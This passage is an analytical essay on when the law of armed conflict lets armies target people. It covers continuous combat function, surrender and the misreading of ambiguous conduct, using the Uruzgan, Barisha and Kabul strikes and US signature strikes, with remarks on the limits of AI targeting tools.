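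The test of direct causation excludes recruiters, financiers and propagandists from the category, as well as people who only buy, smuggle, make or maintain weapons outside specific military operations. A smuggler who brings rifles over the border to a depot therefore remains a civilian, even if he does it regularly, but someone whose regular job is to carry ammunition to fighters in firing positions probably does not.

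It is less clear how an enemy is supposed to establish any of this. When a fighter has no uniform, the ICRC relies on "conclusive behaviour", such as repeated participation. This is hard to reconcile with the revolving door, under which a civilian who attacks repeatedly is still protected between attacks, since the same attacks may show that he is not a civilian at all. The enemy has to distinguish the two cases by the circumstances, meaning evidence that the attacker acts for the group and that the group has given him a job.

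Gaggioli complains that the ICRC devotes a single paragraph to identifying members and that none of its examples concerns function. A uniform suggests membership whatever the wearer does, while repeated participation is a test of conduct. She would look for evidence that the group has trained the person to fight, armed him, chosen his targets or helped him plan an attack. She would not accept a few nights in a guest house used by terrorists, family ties with fighters, visits to an extremist mosque or a pledge of allegiance as sufficient on their own. A single attack shows only direct participation on that occasion. Her list is more useful than the ICRC's examples, but aerial surveillance will rarely provide the evidence it requires. A drone might film a man at a training camp, for example, but not the group assigning him a target.

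The experts who advised the ICRC made a practical distinction between responding to an attack and carrying out a planned operation. Soldiers responding to an attack usually know little about the people in front of them and have to judge by what those people are doing, so their response would generally last only as long as the hostile acts. If an army has solid intelligence about someone's function, it can plan an operation against him that takes place when he is doing nothing hostile. A classifier that sees only the present scene has similarly limited information to the soldiers under attack, even if an analyst is using it on another continent with no time pressure.

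### Leaving the fight

A member who gives up his function becomes a civilian again. According to the ICRC, he need not announce this but can show it through his behaviour, for example by moving away from the group for good and returning to civilian life, or by permanently taking up a political or administrative job. The behaviour needed to show it will vary with the place and the conflict, and in case of doubt the ICRC would presume that he is protected as a civilian.

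The United States asks for more, and its *Law of War Manual* quotes Watkin's view that people who participate repeatedly must make an "affirmative disengagement". A draft Canadian manual, which Boothby quotes, requires members of armed groups to disengage "in a manner objectively recognizable to the adversary". Boothby puts the risk of misunderstanding on the person who chose to fight. If an attacker takes reasonable precautions but kills a man who has stopped participating, Boothby considers the killing wrongful but not criminal, because the attacker made a mistake of fact.

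That allocation of risk has some appeal when a man has fought by choice and could easily make his withdrawal known. It works badly in the case Hathaway and colleagues describe, where a village lookout wants to stop but fears that the armed group will punish him if he renounces it openly. He also has no obvious way to tell a foreign air force that he has stopped, and trying to do so may expose him to attack. Hathaway and colleagues conclude that affirmative disengagement may be impossible in practice.

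Schmitt suggests a long period without participation as an alternative to an open break. He cites Al Ginco v. Obama (2009), in which a US court deciding whether the government could keep a man in custody asked whether his earlier relationship with al-Qaeda or the Taliban had eroded. The court considered what the relationship had been, what had happened since and how much time had passed, and found that the relationship had ended. The man had a lawyer, whereas a targeting officer would have to answer much the same questions from intelligence files.

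### One man's week

Suppose a man plants a bomb on Monday, farms on Tuesday and carries food to fighters on Wednesday. In the ICRC's view, when the enemy may attack him depends on whether he has a combat role in the fighters' group. If he does not, the enemy may attack him on Monday, from his preparations for the bombing until he has put his tools away and gone back to other things. On Tuesday the authorities may arrest him for Monday's bomb, but the army may not target him. On Wednesday he supports the fighters only indirectly, so the enemy still may not target him. He could be killed in an attack on the fighters, however, and the attacker must count him as a civilian when weighing the expected harm. If laying bombs is his standing job for the group, the enemy may attack him on all three days.

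Watkin defines membership more broadly. In a 2004 article he reasoned that people who fulfil the same function as combatants within a non-state organisation are "logically subject to targeting" under the same rules. An enemy may attack a state army's cooks and supply troops, so a man whose regular work for the group is delivering food would be a target even if he had never touched a bomb. Watkin also reads direct participation broadly. The American manual takes a passage from him, quoted by Hathaway and colleagues, that includes "the provision of a safe house and food" among the acts that count. On that view, a man outside the group could be participating directly by making Wednesday's delivery if it served a planned attack. An outsider who had planted one bomb would still be protected on Tuesday, because Watkin asks for affirmative disengagement only after repeated participation.

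Under Boothby's reading of "for such time", a man who plants a bomb on Monday as an isolated act loses protection while he prepares it, plants it and travels all the way home. If the bomb is one of a series that week, he loses protection for the whole week. Neither result depends on whether he is a member of an armed group.

| | Monday: plants a bomb | Tuesday: farms | Wednesday: carries food |
|---|---|---|---|
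| ICRC, no combat role in a group | Attack allowed during the operation | No attack | No attack |
| ICRC, continuous combat function | Attack allowed | Attack allowed | Attack allowed |
| Watkin, outside the group, single bomb | Attack allowed during the operation | No attack | Attack allowed if the food serves a planned attack |
| Watkin, member, including in a support role | Attack allowed | Attack allowed | Attack allowed |
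| Boothby, isolated act | Attack allowed, with a longer period before and after | No attack | No attack, unless the delivery is itself preparation for combat |
| Boothby, one of a series | Attack allowed | Attack allowed | Attack allowed |

Which row applies depends on what the man did in earlier weeks, his relationship with the group and the legal view the attacking state has adopted, so unbroken footage of all three days would not be enough to identify it. Even where the table shows that an attack is allowed, the attacker must take precautions and refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

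The argument over the food carrier is partly about fairness. Watkin objects that it is unequal to protect an armed group's cook when the group may kill the army's cook. Gaggioli replies that there is little or no military need to kill cooks. Others answer that a state can hire civilians to cook, and that it accepts the consequences if it puts them in uniform. Schmitt argues more broadly that the ICRC's interpretations "skew the balance towards humanity", and warns that states will view the whole Guidance sceptically as a result.

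The ICRC's position seems better suited to decisions based on observed behaviour. People feed fighters out of fear, kinship or commerce as well as loyalty, and a test that allows people to be attacked for delivering food relies on the observer to tell these motives apart. Watkin's test may be workable for an army that has the group's payroll, but it is dangerous when video is the only evidence.

### The pursuit of the 7 October attackers

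In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that an Israeli task force had identified and killed hundreds of people involved in the attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 Israelis. The force reportedly uses captured videos, facial recognition, intercepted communications and location data. Its targets have ranged from a man who drove a tractor through the border fence to Ezzedin al-Haddad, who had become head of Hamas's armed wing and was reportedly rebuilding its military strength.

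Just Security's *“Hunting” the October 7 Attackers* (2026) examines when the law of armed conflict permits killing people involved in the attack. Almost everyone directly associated with it was a lawful target while preparing it, carrying it out and returning to Gaza. Such a person may be attacked now only if he is a current member of an organised armed group or is currently taking a direct part in hostilities. Past participation may be evidence of either, but it is not itself a ground for attack.

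Al-Haddad's position made his status easy to judge, though the strike also killed his wife, his daughter and several other civilians, whose expected deaths the army had to weigh. The tractor driver's status is harder to judge. Even if the recognition software has found the right man and the video shows beyond doubt that he participated directly in hostilities, he may have had civilian protection for more than two years since then. To show that he is a lawful target now, investigators would need evidence that he belongs to the armed wing or is preparing another attack.

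The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein read "for such time" broadly, looking as far "upstream" and "downstream" from the fighting as is reasonably required. Just Security concludes that even on his reading, the vast majority of participants could no longer be targeted on the basis of their participation alone. Israel's Supreme Court said in 2006 that an army should not attack a civilian who took part in hostilities once or sporadically and has since cut his connection with them, entirely or for a lengthy period.

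Israeli media reported that the army's international law division took the same view, that lethal force is preventive and cannot punish past acts, and that some proposed strikes did not go ahead for this reason. An army spokesperson appeared to reject those reports, saying the policy was to act against all participants "regardless of their membership in a terrorist organization", in accordance with international law. If the army does choose whom to kill this way, its policy is hard to reconcile with international law. A participant who has left the fight may no longer be attacked, though he can still be tried for what he did, and hundreds of Gazans are in Israeli custody awaiting trial.

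### Surrender and wounds

Some behaviour restores protection immediately, even to a soldier whom the enemy could otherwise attack at any time. Under article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a person is hors de combat if he is in the enemy's power, if he clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or if wounds or sickness have left him unconscious or otherwise unable to defend himself. This applies only if he refrains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. An attacker who sees that a target has become hors de combat must call off the attack.

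Many of these states resemble others that give no protection. A soldier walking away from a battle without his rifle may be surrendering or withdrawing to fetch another. A soldier lying still may be unconscious from blood loss, which protects him from attack, or asleep, which does not. According to the ICRC, a soldier who has only suspended fighting is not protected either, because the law requires members of armed forces to have laid down their arms or otherwise dropped out of the fight.

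The philosopher Robert Sparrow asked in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) whether it would be ethical to use autonomous weapons that could not reliably recognise surrender. He answered that this inability need not rule a weapon out if the target has little opportunity to surrender between launch and impact. He expected highly autonomous weapons, and those with a long interval between release and impact, to remain controversial until they could recognise surrender reliably.

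Sparrow's condition about time largely answers the common objection that armies lawfully use artillery shells, which cannot recognise surrender either. Few people can surrender to a shell in flight, but a machine that patrols an area for hours may encounter a man with his hands up. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued more optimistically in 2010 that a robot need not protect itself and so can hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. Being able to wait and look again is a real advantage, but only if the machine can eventually identify what it is looking at or ask someone who can.

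Article 41 also protects a person whom the attacker "should" recognise as hors de combat in the circumstances. An army should not be able to narrow that duty by sending a machine that detects less than a soldier would. The sensible reading is that the duty falls on the people who choose the weapon, and that they should not send it where they expect people to surrender to it and know that it will not detect the surrender.

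Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones operated by people. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier under attack from Ukrainian drones signalled to one of them that he wanted to surrender. The Ukrainians watching the video decided to spare him, and a drone dropped a note telling him to follow the drone. He reached their lines on foot, the Wall Street Journal reported the following month. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had taken prisoners in the Kharkiv region using only drones and ground robots. The Russians had held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender.

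These cases show that a soldier can surrender to an uncrewed machine, which some people had doubted. They are poor evidence that a machine could accept a surrender without human help, because it was people who understood the improvised gestures and cardboard, stopped the attack and found a way to reply. Armies could agree on a standard signal that software would recognise more easily, but it would protect only soldiers who knew it and could make it. It would also be easy to fake, which raises the problem of perfidy.

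Recognising wounds has had more technical attention, mainly for rescue. In the Triage Challenge, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, teams send drones and ground robots among actors and mannequins to find casualties and assess their injuries from a distance. It held its second annual field event in 2025. Sensors that can detect heavy bleeding or laboured breathing would be useful to a weapon too, but while a rescue robot can treat the people on the ground as casualties, a weapon would have to distinguish a wounded man from one who is taking cover or crawling towards a rifle. Missing a single casualty could mean an unlawful killing. A relevant test would include such people and report how often the machine failed to recognise someone who was surrendering or incapacitated, separately from its overall accuracy.

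### Beyond the present frame

A system that judged when protection begins and ends would need a record of a person's earlier acts, his ties to a group and any sign that he has left it. That record will probably contain more evidence of fighting than of giving it up. An analyst can log when and where a man planted a bomb, but a man who gives up fighting mostly just stops appearing in the log. He would also be missing from the log if a drone had been watching another village. Unless the system also records when observers were looking and saw nothing hostile, old evidence will keep counting against him long after it has stopped being informative.

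The system would also need context that connects the acts. A journey is a deployment only if it is linked to an operation, and the significance of a food delivery depends on whether the carrier has a combat role. Some of this information can come from informants, captured documents or intercepted calls. The system should record the date of each item, so that an officer who sees the label "fighter" can tell whether it describes the person's conduct last night or in 2023.

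Finally, somebody has to be able to stop the attack. The ICRC reads the duty to cancel or suspend an attack as continuing after it has begun, so earlier approval does not settle whether the attack may continue. An officer using a decision-support system can watch the target until the last moment and abort. An autonomous weapon would have to detect by itself a change such as a surrender, or keep a working link to someone who could, and jamming may cut that link at that moment.

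## What happens when the same act has an innocent explanation?

Even a complete record of a person's acts helps an army only if someone interprets each act correctly. This is hardest with acts that both fighters and civilians perform, such as digging, driving towards soldiers or talking on a phone. How much an observer learns from such an act depends on how much more often fighters do it than civilians in the same place. Suppose four in five men who plant roadside bombs carry a shovel, and so do four in five farmers who go out to clear a ditch. If an observer thinks a man is equally likely to be either, seeing a shovel should not change his mind, and neither should seeing ten more acts that are equally common in both groups. If only one farmer in five carried a shovel, seeing it would make the man four times as likely to be a bomber as a farmer.

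### Where the ambiguity comes from

Civilians and fighters do some of the same things for different reasons. Erica Gaston's *When Looks Could Kill* (2017) draws on more than 75 interviews to compare how American, British, French and German forces identified threats in Afghanistan. Soldiers there mistook farmers digging irrigation ditches for men planting bombs and shot them. A British journalist on patrol in Helmand saw American troops shoot a man crossing a river with a yellow jerry can. Afghans carry water and petrol in these cans, but insurgents also made bombs from them. The man turned out to have no weapon or bomb-making materials. Someone filming a convoy may likewise be preparing an ambush or a news report, and a man may carry a rifle to fight or to protect his family where there are no police.

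Observers can also cause the behaviour they are trying to interpret. When soldiers break into a house at night, fighters may run to reach a better position and civilians may run out of fear. Troops in Afghanistan shot people who ran, treating flight as a tactical manoeuvre. A woman who shone a light at soldiers coming through her door might just want to see who they were, but one former senior US commander told Gaston that even she would be showing hostile intent, because she would be lighting them up for the enemy.

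Missing context can make an innocent act look suspicious. A US commander described soldiers firing on a car that was speeding to get a pregnant woman to a hospital. The soldiers had followed their rules, but they did not know why the car was speeding. Armies can sometimes learn such things from people who know the area, but rarely in the few seconds available at a checkpoint.

Some acts would remain ambiguous even if the observer knew the surroundings perfectly, because their purpose can't be seen. A French commander gave Gaston the example of a shepherd talking on his phone while a convoy leaves a base. The shepherd could be calling an insurgent or his brother, and an observer would see the same thing. The commander took the shepherd to be passing on the convoy's position but would not have ordered anyone to shoot him, and he thought many other forces would have fired.

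### Hostile intent

Rules of engagement are a state's instructions to its troops about when they may use force. The American rules of 2005 allow troops to fire in self-defence at anyone who shows hostile intent, which they define as "the threat of imminent use of force". According to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), this definition gives soldiers little guidance. The rules specify only that "imminent" does not necessarily mean "immediate or instantaneous", and they set no limit on how far in the future the use of force may be. The clinic considers this definition broader than those in NATO's rules and earlier American ones.

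The experts whom the ICRC consulted on direct participation in hostilities generally thought it "unhelpful, confusing or even dangerous" to define direct participation by hostile intent. Hostile intent is a term used in rules of engagement, which reflect national policy as well as law. For political reasons, a government may forbid its troops to shoot at some people who are taking a direct part in hostilities. It may also let them shoot in self-defence at a violent criminal who has nothing to do with the conflict. If hostile intent defined direct participation, a civilian's legal protection would vary with each government's rules of engagement.

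In practice, soldiers often decide whom to shoot by judging hostile intent. Gaston (2019) notes in *Soldier Self-Defense Symposium* that IHL contains no rule on soldiers' self-defence and that few states have fully explained the standards their forces apply. Yet most international soldiers who fired their weapons in Afghanistan were responding to an ambush, a bomb or a suspected attacker at a checkpoint, and their authority usually came from self-defence or the related rules on hostile acts and intent. A soldier in that position judges whether someone looks like an imminent threat and may never consider whether the person is a fighter or a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, although IHL still governs the attack. The United States has also used this reasoning to justify air strikes in Syria and Somalia, since it treats self-defence as available wherever its troops or their partners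 are present.

The available figures suggest that mistaken judgements of hostile intent led to many civilian deaths in Afghanistan. Using United Nations data, the Harvard clinic counted 2,050 civilians killed there from 2008 to 2013 in three kinds of operation that often depend on judgements of intent: checkpoint and convoy protection, searches including night raids, and air strikes. They made up about 70 per cent of civilian deaths caused by international and Afghan government forces. Nobody has published how many of the 2,050 died because of a mistaken judgement. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force, gave more direct evidence. *Dangerous feelings*, a post from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, quotes him as admitting that his troops had shot "an amazing number of people", none of whom had proved to be a real threat. The officers who investigated these deaths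 nevertheless often concluded that the victims had shown some form of hostile intent.

Soldiers have good reasons to want broad rules. They may have only seconds to react to a suicide bomber, and a British soldier told Gaston that narrow limits meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". Narrow rules can endanger civilians too. A human rights investigator said armed gangs in the Central African Republic taunted French troops because they knew the troops could do very little to stop them. But armies can reduce mistakes without giving up self-defence. The clinic credits new orders on checkpoints, night raids and air strikes in Afghanistan with reducing civilian casualties.

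Writing these rules into software would expose some of their vagueness. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that AI systems need precise parameters where the law leaves commanders room for judgement. An officer can tell troops to fire on a vehicle that fails to stop, but a programmer would have to specify a distance, a speed and the time a driver has to react to a warning. Making an army choose those numbers in advance would be useful, but nobody could tell from them why a particular driver kept going.

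### The Uruzgan convoy, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops were operating in Khod, a village in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province. Intercepted communications described insurgents massing to attack them. About seven miles away, two SUVs and a pickup truck were travelling through the mountains. A Predator drone crew in Nevada, video screeners in Florida, an AC-130 crew and the special forces unit on the ground watched the vehicles for more than four hours (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011, *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*).

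The special forces commander could not see the convoy himself and came to believe that it was carrying insurgents who were trying to outflank his force and reinforce the fighters near the village. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), somebody spotted two children near the vehicles, but the Predator crew led the commander to believe that only armed insurgents were inside. A helicopter attacked with missiles and rockets, and its crew stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing that suggested women and children.

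The people in the vehicles were all civilians from a group of poor villages in the neighbouring province, as the blog Geographical Imaginations explains in *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. The attack killed up to 23 of them and injured 12. The wounded included a woman and three children.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the American investigation, found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) also lists failures at the command posts that should have analysed the crew's reports. The ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or which way they were going, although the theory that they were reinforcements depended on their direction. Ignoring evidence against a favoured explanation is a standard example of confirmation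 bias, although the published summary does not use that term. McChrystal reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

McHale praised the commander for waiting several hours before attacking, but found that the drone crew and command posts had wasted the time. Extra observers did not correct the mistake either. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, which draws on the investigation file, the screeners' commander in Florida doubled the staff at every position, but they all watched the same narrow picture. Meanwhile, the drone crew's exchanges with the air controller on the ground gave the hostile interpretation what the blog calls "interpretive momentum".

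### The van at Barisha, October 2019

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. During the raid, American aircraft fired on a van on a nearby road, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo and wounding their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat, who lost his right hand. NPR, the American public radio network, first reported the case that December in *Syrians Say U.S. Helicopter Fire Killed Civilians During The Raid On Baghdadi* (2019), citing residents and medical staff.

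The role of software became public only in 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes its account from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people and objects in drone video and other images, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack. On this account, the software only detected a vehicle. Nothing suggests that it identified the men as fighters or predicted what they would do. Shabibi calls the strike "AI-powered", which is misleading if it implies that a machine judged the van to be hostile. The detection still mattered, because it drew the attention of armed and anxious people to a van they might otherwise have overlooked.

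NPR sued for the Pentagon's confidential 2020 report on the strike and described it in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023). At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had just fought other people. It turned towards the compound, with American soldiers about 344 metres ahead. Nobody tried to warn it off as it drove 165 metres down the road. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. The van kept moving and the aircraft hit it. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, later said that the van had "displayed hostile intent" and that militants unconnected with Islamic State had been heading for the scene.

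The men were judged a threat largely because they did not heed the warning. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour, the driver had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. At 30 miles per hour, he would have had half that. With so little time, a driver who wanted to stop might well have kept going, just like one who did not want to. The troops had also fired two volleys near the village earlier that night to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat said he and his friends saw no such warning.

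After the first hit, a pilot took further explosions as a sign that the van was carrying weapons. The men ran from the wreck and US forces fired at them again. In its report, the Pentagon could not establish what had exploded. Officials initially suggested that the van had fired on American helicopters, but an official wrote in a 2020 email that it had not. The military found no weapons, according to NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020), but this is limited evidence of innocence because there is no indication that investigators visited the site.

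Barakat says the three were farm labourers taking the shortest route home from an olive press, and did not know that Baghdadi or American troops were nearby. A group that represents him has receipts showing that he was transporting olives in the days before the strike. The US military rejected his claim in 2020, apparently without speaking to him, and maintained that the men were enemy combatants. One of its analysts had recommended a top-secret annex setting out any intelligence that they were combatants. Central Command later told NPR that it had no record of anyone producing one.

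In 2024 Central Command told NPR that a second review was nearly finished and would make a "final determination" of the men's status. According to Shabibi, Central Command never released the result. The three are therefore still officially combatants, and no investigator has publicly found confirmation bias. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian casualties, regards the case as a misidentification. Ryan Goodman, a former Defense Department lawyer, points out that the 2020 report concentrates on whether the troops acted reasonably, which does not settle whether they were right. The public evidence favours Barakat's account, though the military may hold unreleased intelligence.

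### The Kabul strike, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, Islamic State's Afghan branch (ISIS-K) attacked Kabul airport, killing 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans. Over the next three days, American forces received more than 60 reports of further threats, many mentioning a white Toyota Corolla. According to McKenzie's briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021), as many as six Reaper drones were watching a compound that analysts had linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla arrived on 29 August.

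The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The last column below relies mainly on New York Times reporting that the NZ Herald republished.

| Time | What the drones showed | What the strike team inferred | What was probably happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | Two men get out at the compound and collect a bag from a third | The car belongs to the expected plot | Ahmadi is fetching his boss's laptop |
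| 11:19 a.m. | Three men unload bags and jugs elsewhere | An ISIS-K leader, whom a fresh report describes as delivering supplies, may be involved | The men are at the aid organisation's office |
| 2:00 to 3:47 p.m. | Men load the boot at the same place | The packages are explosives | They are loading water containers |
| 4:51 p.m. | The car backs into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport and a man approaches it | The car could reach the airport quickly and the man is an accomplice | Ahmadi has come home and his cousin is meeting him |

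At 4:53 p.m. a Hellfire missile hit the car, killing three men and seven children. McKenzie first treated the strike as a success, then acknowledged on 17 September that it was a mistake. The team had fired under self-defence rules that required "reasonable certainty" about the target and the absence of civilians.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a fact sheet on his classified report, he found no violation of the law of war and attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". He told reporters that confirmation bias means interpreting a series of reports to support one assumption without considering others, and that the team could also have interpreted this intelligence as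 benign (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Investigators could see a child in the video two minutes before the strike, though Said thought the child was easy to miss.

Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes Said calling the team's conclusion "not unreasonable; it just turned out to be incorrect". That may be fair for any single step, such as suspecting the laptop bag, which resembled one that had held explosives in the airport attack. It is less convincing for the whole day, because the team was counting ordinary behaviour as confirmation. Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*, citing New York Times reporting on Central Command's file, describes analysts taking the men's careful handling of packages as a sign of explosives and an "erratic route" as an attempt to avoid surveillance. People also handle laptops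 and full water containers carefully, and anyone running errands in a city may take an odd route.

### How confirmation bias works on ambiguous acts

In each of these cases, the target would have been lawful if the attackers had been right about the facts. Insurgents on their way to join a battle and a driver taking a bomb to an airport are both taking part in hostilities. A better legal definition alone would therefore not have prevented the attacks. The people watching assumed early on that the targets were hostile and interpreted their acts accordingly, though an innocent explanation fitted those acts about as well.

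Suspicion in Kabul began with a common car at what may have been the wrong building. McKenzie maintained that the compound was connected with ISIS-K, and said militants fired rockets from there the next day. The New York Times found that Ahmadi had probably stopped at his boss's home, and one senior official said analysts were considering whether the real safe house was next door. The Corolla in the intelligence reports never turned up. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* points out that the Corolla is Afghanistan's most common car and that Ahmadi was taking water home because his supply was unreliable. Each of his errands was weak evidence of a plot, and together they were not much stronger.

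The strike team also classified the man who came to meet the car as a conspirator, because he was meeting the driver, Ahmadi. The man was a former contractor for the US military.

The results of a strike can seem to confirm the reason for it. After the strikes in Barisha and Kabul, officials cited a second explosion as evidence that the vehicle had contained explosives. Further analysis of the Kabul strike found that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* reports that analysts believed within three hours that the missile had killed three children. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still called the strike "righteous" three days after it happened.

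Said recommended better information-sharing among the people involved and procedures to reduce confirmation bias. One method is red-teaming, in which a colleague is assigned to argue for other explanations. It might have worked at Kabul, since the innocent explanation was an ordinary one. Said stressed that the strike took place under unusual pressure and that people should not generalise from it. A former US official replied in Just Security that the military had developed its methods for identifying the target over many years. What happened in Uruzgan eleven years earlier supports that reply. Another team there had watched for hours but disregarded signs that its theory was wrong, so longer surveillance helps only if someone uses the time to test the theory.

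### Threat and responsibility

Philosophers call a person liable to attack if attacking him would not wrong him. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argues that people have a right not to be attacked unless they lose it through something they do. In his view, soldiers on both sides lose it equally, by becoming dangerous to others. Jeff McMahan disagrees in *Killing in War* (2009), where he argues that liability comes from moral responsibility for an unjust threat. An invader who is responsible for his part in an unjust attack is therefore liable to be killed, but a soldier defending his country against that attack is not, even though he threatens the invaders.

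Conduct is some evidence of liability as Walzer understands it, since a man who aims a rifle is probably dangerous and one who drives quickly towards soldiers may be. It is much poorer evidence of liability as McMahan understands it, because two riflemen on opposite sides can make the same movements while only one is fighting for an unjust cause. An observer would also have to know what each man believed, what he could have found out and whether anyone had forced him to fight, none of which a drone's camera records.

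The people in the Kabul courtyard were not liable on either theory, because none of them posed a threat, even if they appeared to. McMahan illustrates this distinction with a man whose car breaks down near the hiding place of his identical twin, an escaped murderer. The man knocks at a house for help, and the householder reasonably takes him for the murderer and attacks him. The visitor has done nothing to lose his rights, however strong the evidence against him seemed. The householder is blameless but wrong, and McMahan thinks he becomes liable instead. Similarly, a finding that a strike team acted reasonably may excuse the team, but it does not show that the victims had lost their right not to be attacked.

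One reply is that armies can act only on what they can observe. If soldiers had to establish each opponent's responsibility before firing, they could hardly fight, even in a just war. Walzer has objected to McMahan along these lines, arguing that McMahan's account of individual responsibility would suit peacetime better than war. McMahan partly agrees. He distinguishes the morality of war from its laws, and accepts that for practical reasons the laws should treat soldiers on both sides alike.

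This is a good argument for a legal rule based on conduct, but it does not make ambiguous conduct better evidence. When observers cannot tell a bomb from a water container, they can wait, look elsewhere or ask someone. Waiting may put other people at risk, and the team at Kabul believed thousands of lives at the airport were in danger. Walzer himself holds that soldiers must accept some risk to themselves to avoid killing civilians. But some checks carry almost no risk. According to Just Security, the team did not know that the building where Ahmadi's car spent much of the day was an American aid organisation's office, and it could have tried to find out while the car was parked there.

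## What happened when armies attacked people for their patterns of behaviour?

The troops at Uruzgan, Barisha and Kabul thought they were stopping a particular attack. In signature strikes, the United States has also killed people because of a pattern in their behaviour, without being able to name them or necessarily connecting them with any planned attack. A "personality strike", by contrast, targets a known individual, such as Anwar al-Awlaki, the American-born al-Qaeda figure whom the United States killed in Yemen in 2011.

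Analysts have no file on the individual before a signature strike, so the legal case for killing him must rest entirely on his pattern of behaviour. Before a personality strike, they can build such a file and argue about whether it shows a combat role.

### Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia

The practice grew in Pakistan's tribal areas, where the CIA flew drones against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. At first, its operators had to confirm a suspected leader's identity before attacking. Geographical Imaginations (2012) describes a change, reported in early 2008, that let them attack convoys resembling those of leaders on the run if they judged the risk to civilians low. President George W. Bush lowered the threshold again that summer. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes one of his officials on the new standard: "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it."

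Barack Obama objected when he first heard of signature strikes. According to the journalist Daniel Klaidman, the CIA's deputy director told Obama that the agency could see many military-age men associated with terrorist activity but did not always know who they were. Obama replied, "That's not good enough for me." He soon accepted the practice, and the strikes became more frequent.

In April 2012 officials described stricter rules for signature strikes in Yemen. According to ProPublica, these required a clear indication that an al-Qaeda leader was present or that someone was plotting against Americans. Officials said they would not attack foot soldiers who were only fighting the Yemeni government, although outside experts thought some strikes had done so. In 2013 the administration signalled that it would phase out signature strikes, apparently with an exception for Pakistan, but they had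 not ended in Yemen two years later. Roll Call's *Al-Qaeda Leader Killed in Signature-Based Drone Strike* (2015) cites a Washington Post report that the CIA killed Nasir al-Wuhayshi, al-Qaeda's leader in Yemen, without knowing he was among the men it was attacking.

In Somalia the main US target is al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group. Donald Trump loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017 and again after returning to office in 2025. The US military launched 124 strikes in 2025, more than under Bush, Obama and Joe Biden combined, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*. It launched at least 104 more between January and 1 December 2026. These counts do not separate strikes on named people from strikes on unidentified people.

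Nobody outside the government knows what share of American drone strikes were signature strikes. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller calls them the vast majority and gives two supporting figures in *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes*, the Opinio Juris blog post announcing his study of them. Reuters reported in 2010 that only 8 per cent of the 500 "militants" killed by drones since 2008 were senior or mid-level figures, the kind whose names the CIA might have known beforehand. In 2011 an official said signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes.

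Neither figure measures the share of strikes that were based on behaviour. The CIA may know a foot soldier's name, and the official was counting wanted men, who may be a small part of the dead. The outcome of a strike also doesn't show whether it targeted a named person or a pattern of behaviour. Common Dreams (2013) quotes a former military official as saying that the CIA killed most of the people on its list "when they didn't know they were there". An attack that kills only unknown people may also be a failed attempt on a named one. By one count, it took as many as 16 strikes to kill Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban. The evidence supports little more than the estimate that behaviour-based strikes were probably a majority from around 2008 to 2011.

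### Which patterns are enough in law?

Attacking someone whose identity is unknown is not in itself unlawful. Soldiers in battle routinely shoot at strangers, and CNAS's *I Might Need You To Kill* (2013), a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that the law has always relied more on how people behave than on who they are. The United Nations expert Christof Heyns agreed in a memorandum included in *Targeted Killing, Unmanned Aerial Vehicles and EU Policy* (Bhuta, Kreß and colleagues, 2013). He wrote that unidentified people may be attacked if they are taking a direct part in hostilities or have a continuous combat function, "but not otherwise".

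Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, judges signature strikes by the particular pattern of behaviour each relied on. He finds that some clearly comply with the rule of distinction, some violate it as a matter of law, and others require evidence that the United States was unlikely to have. In a lecture reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013), he asked of each strike whether the pattern, if present, would make the person a lawful target, and whether the attackers had enough evidence that it was present. He applied these tests to several of the 14 or so signatures that officials had described to journalists.

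| Signature | Sufficient in law? | What the signature consists of, or depends on |
|---|---|---|
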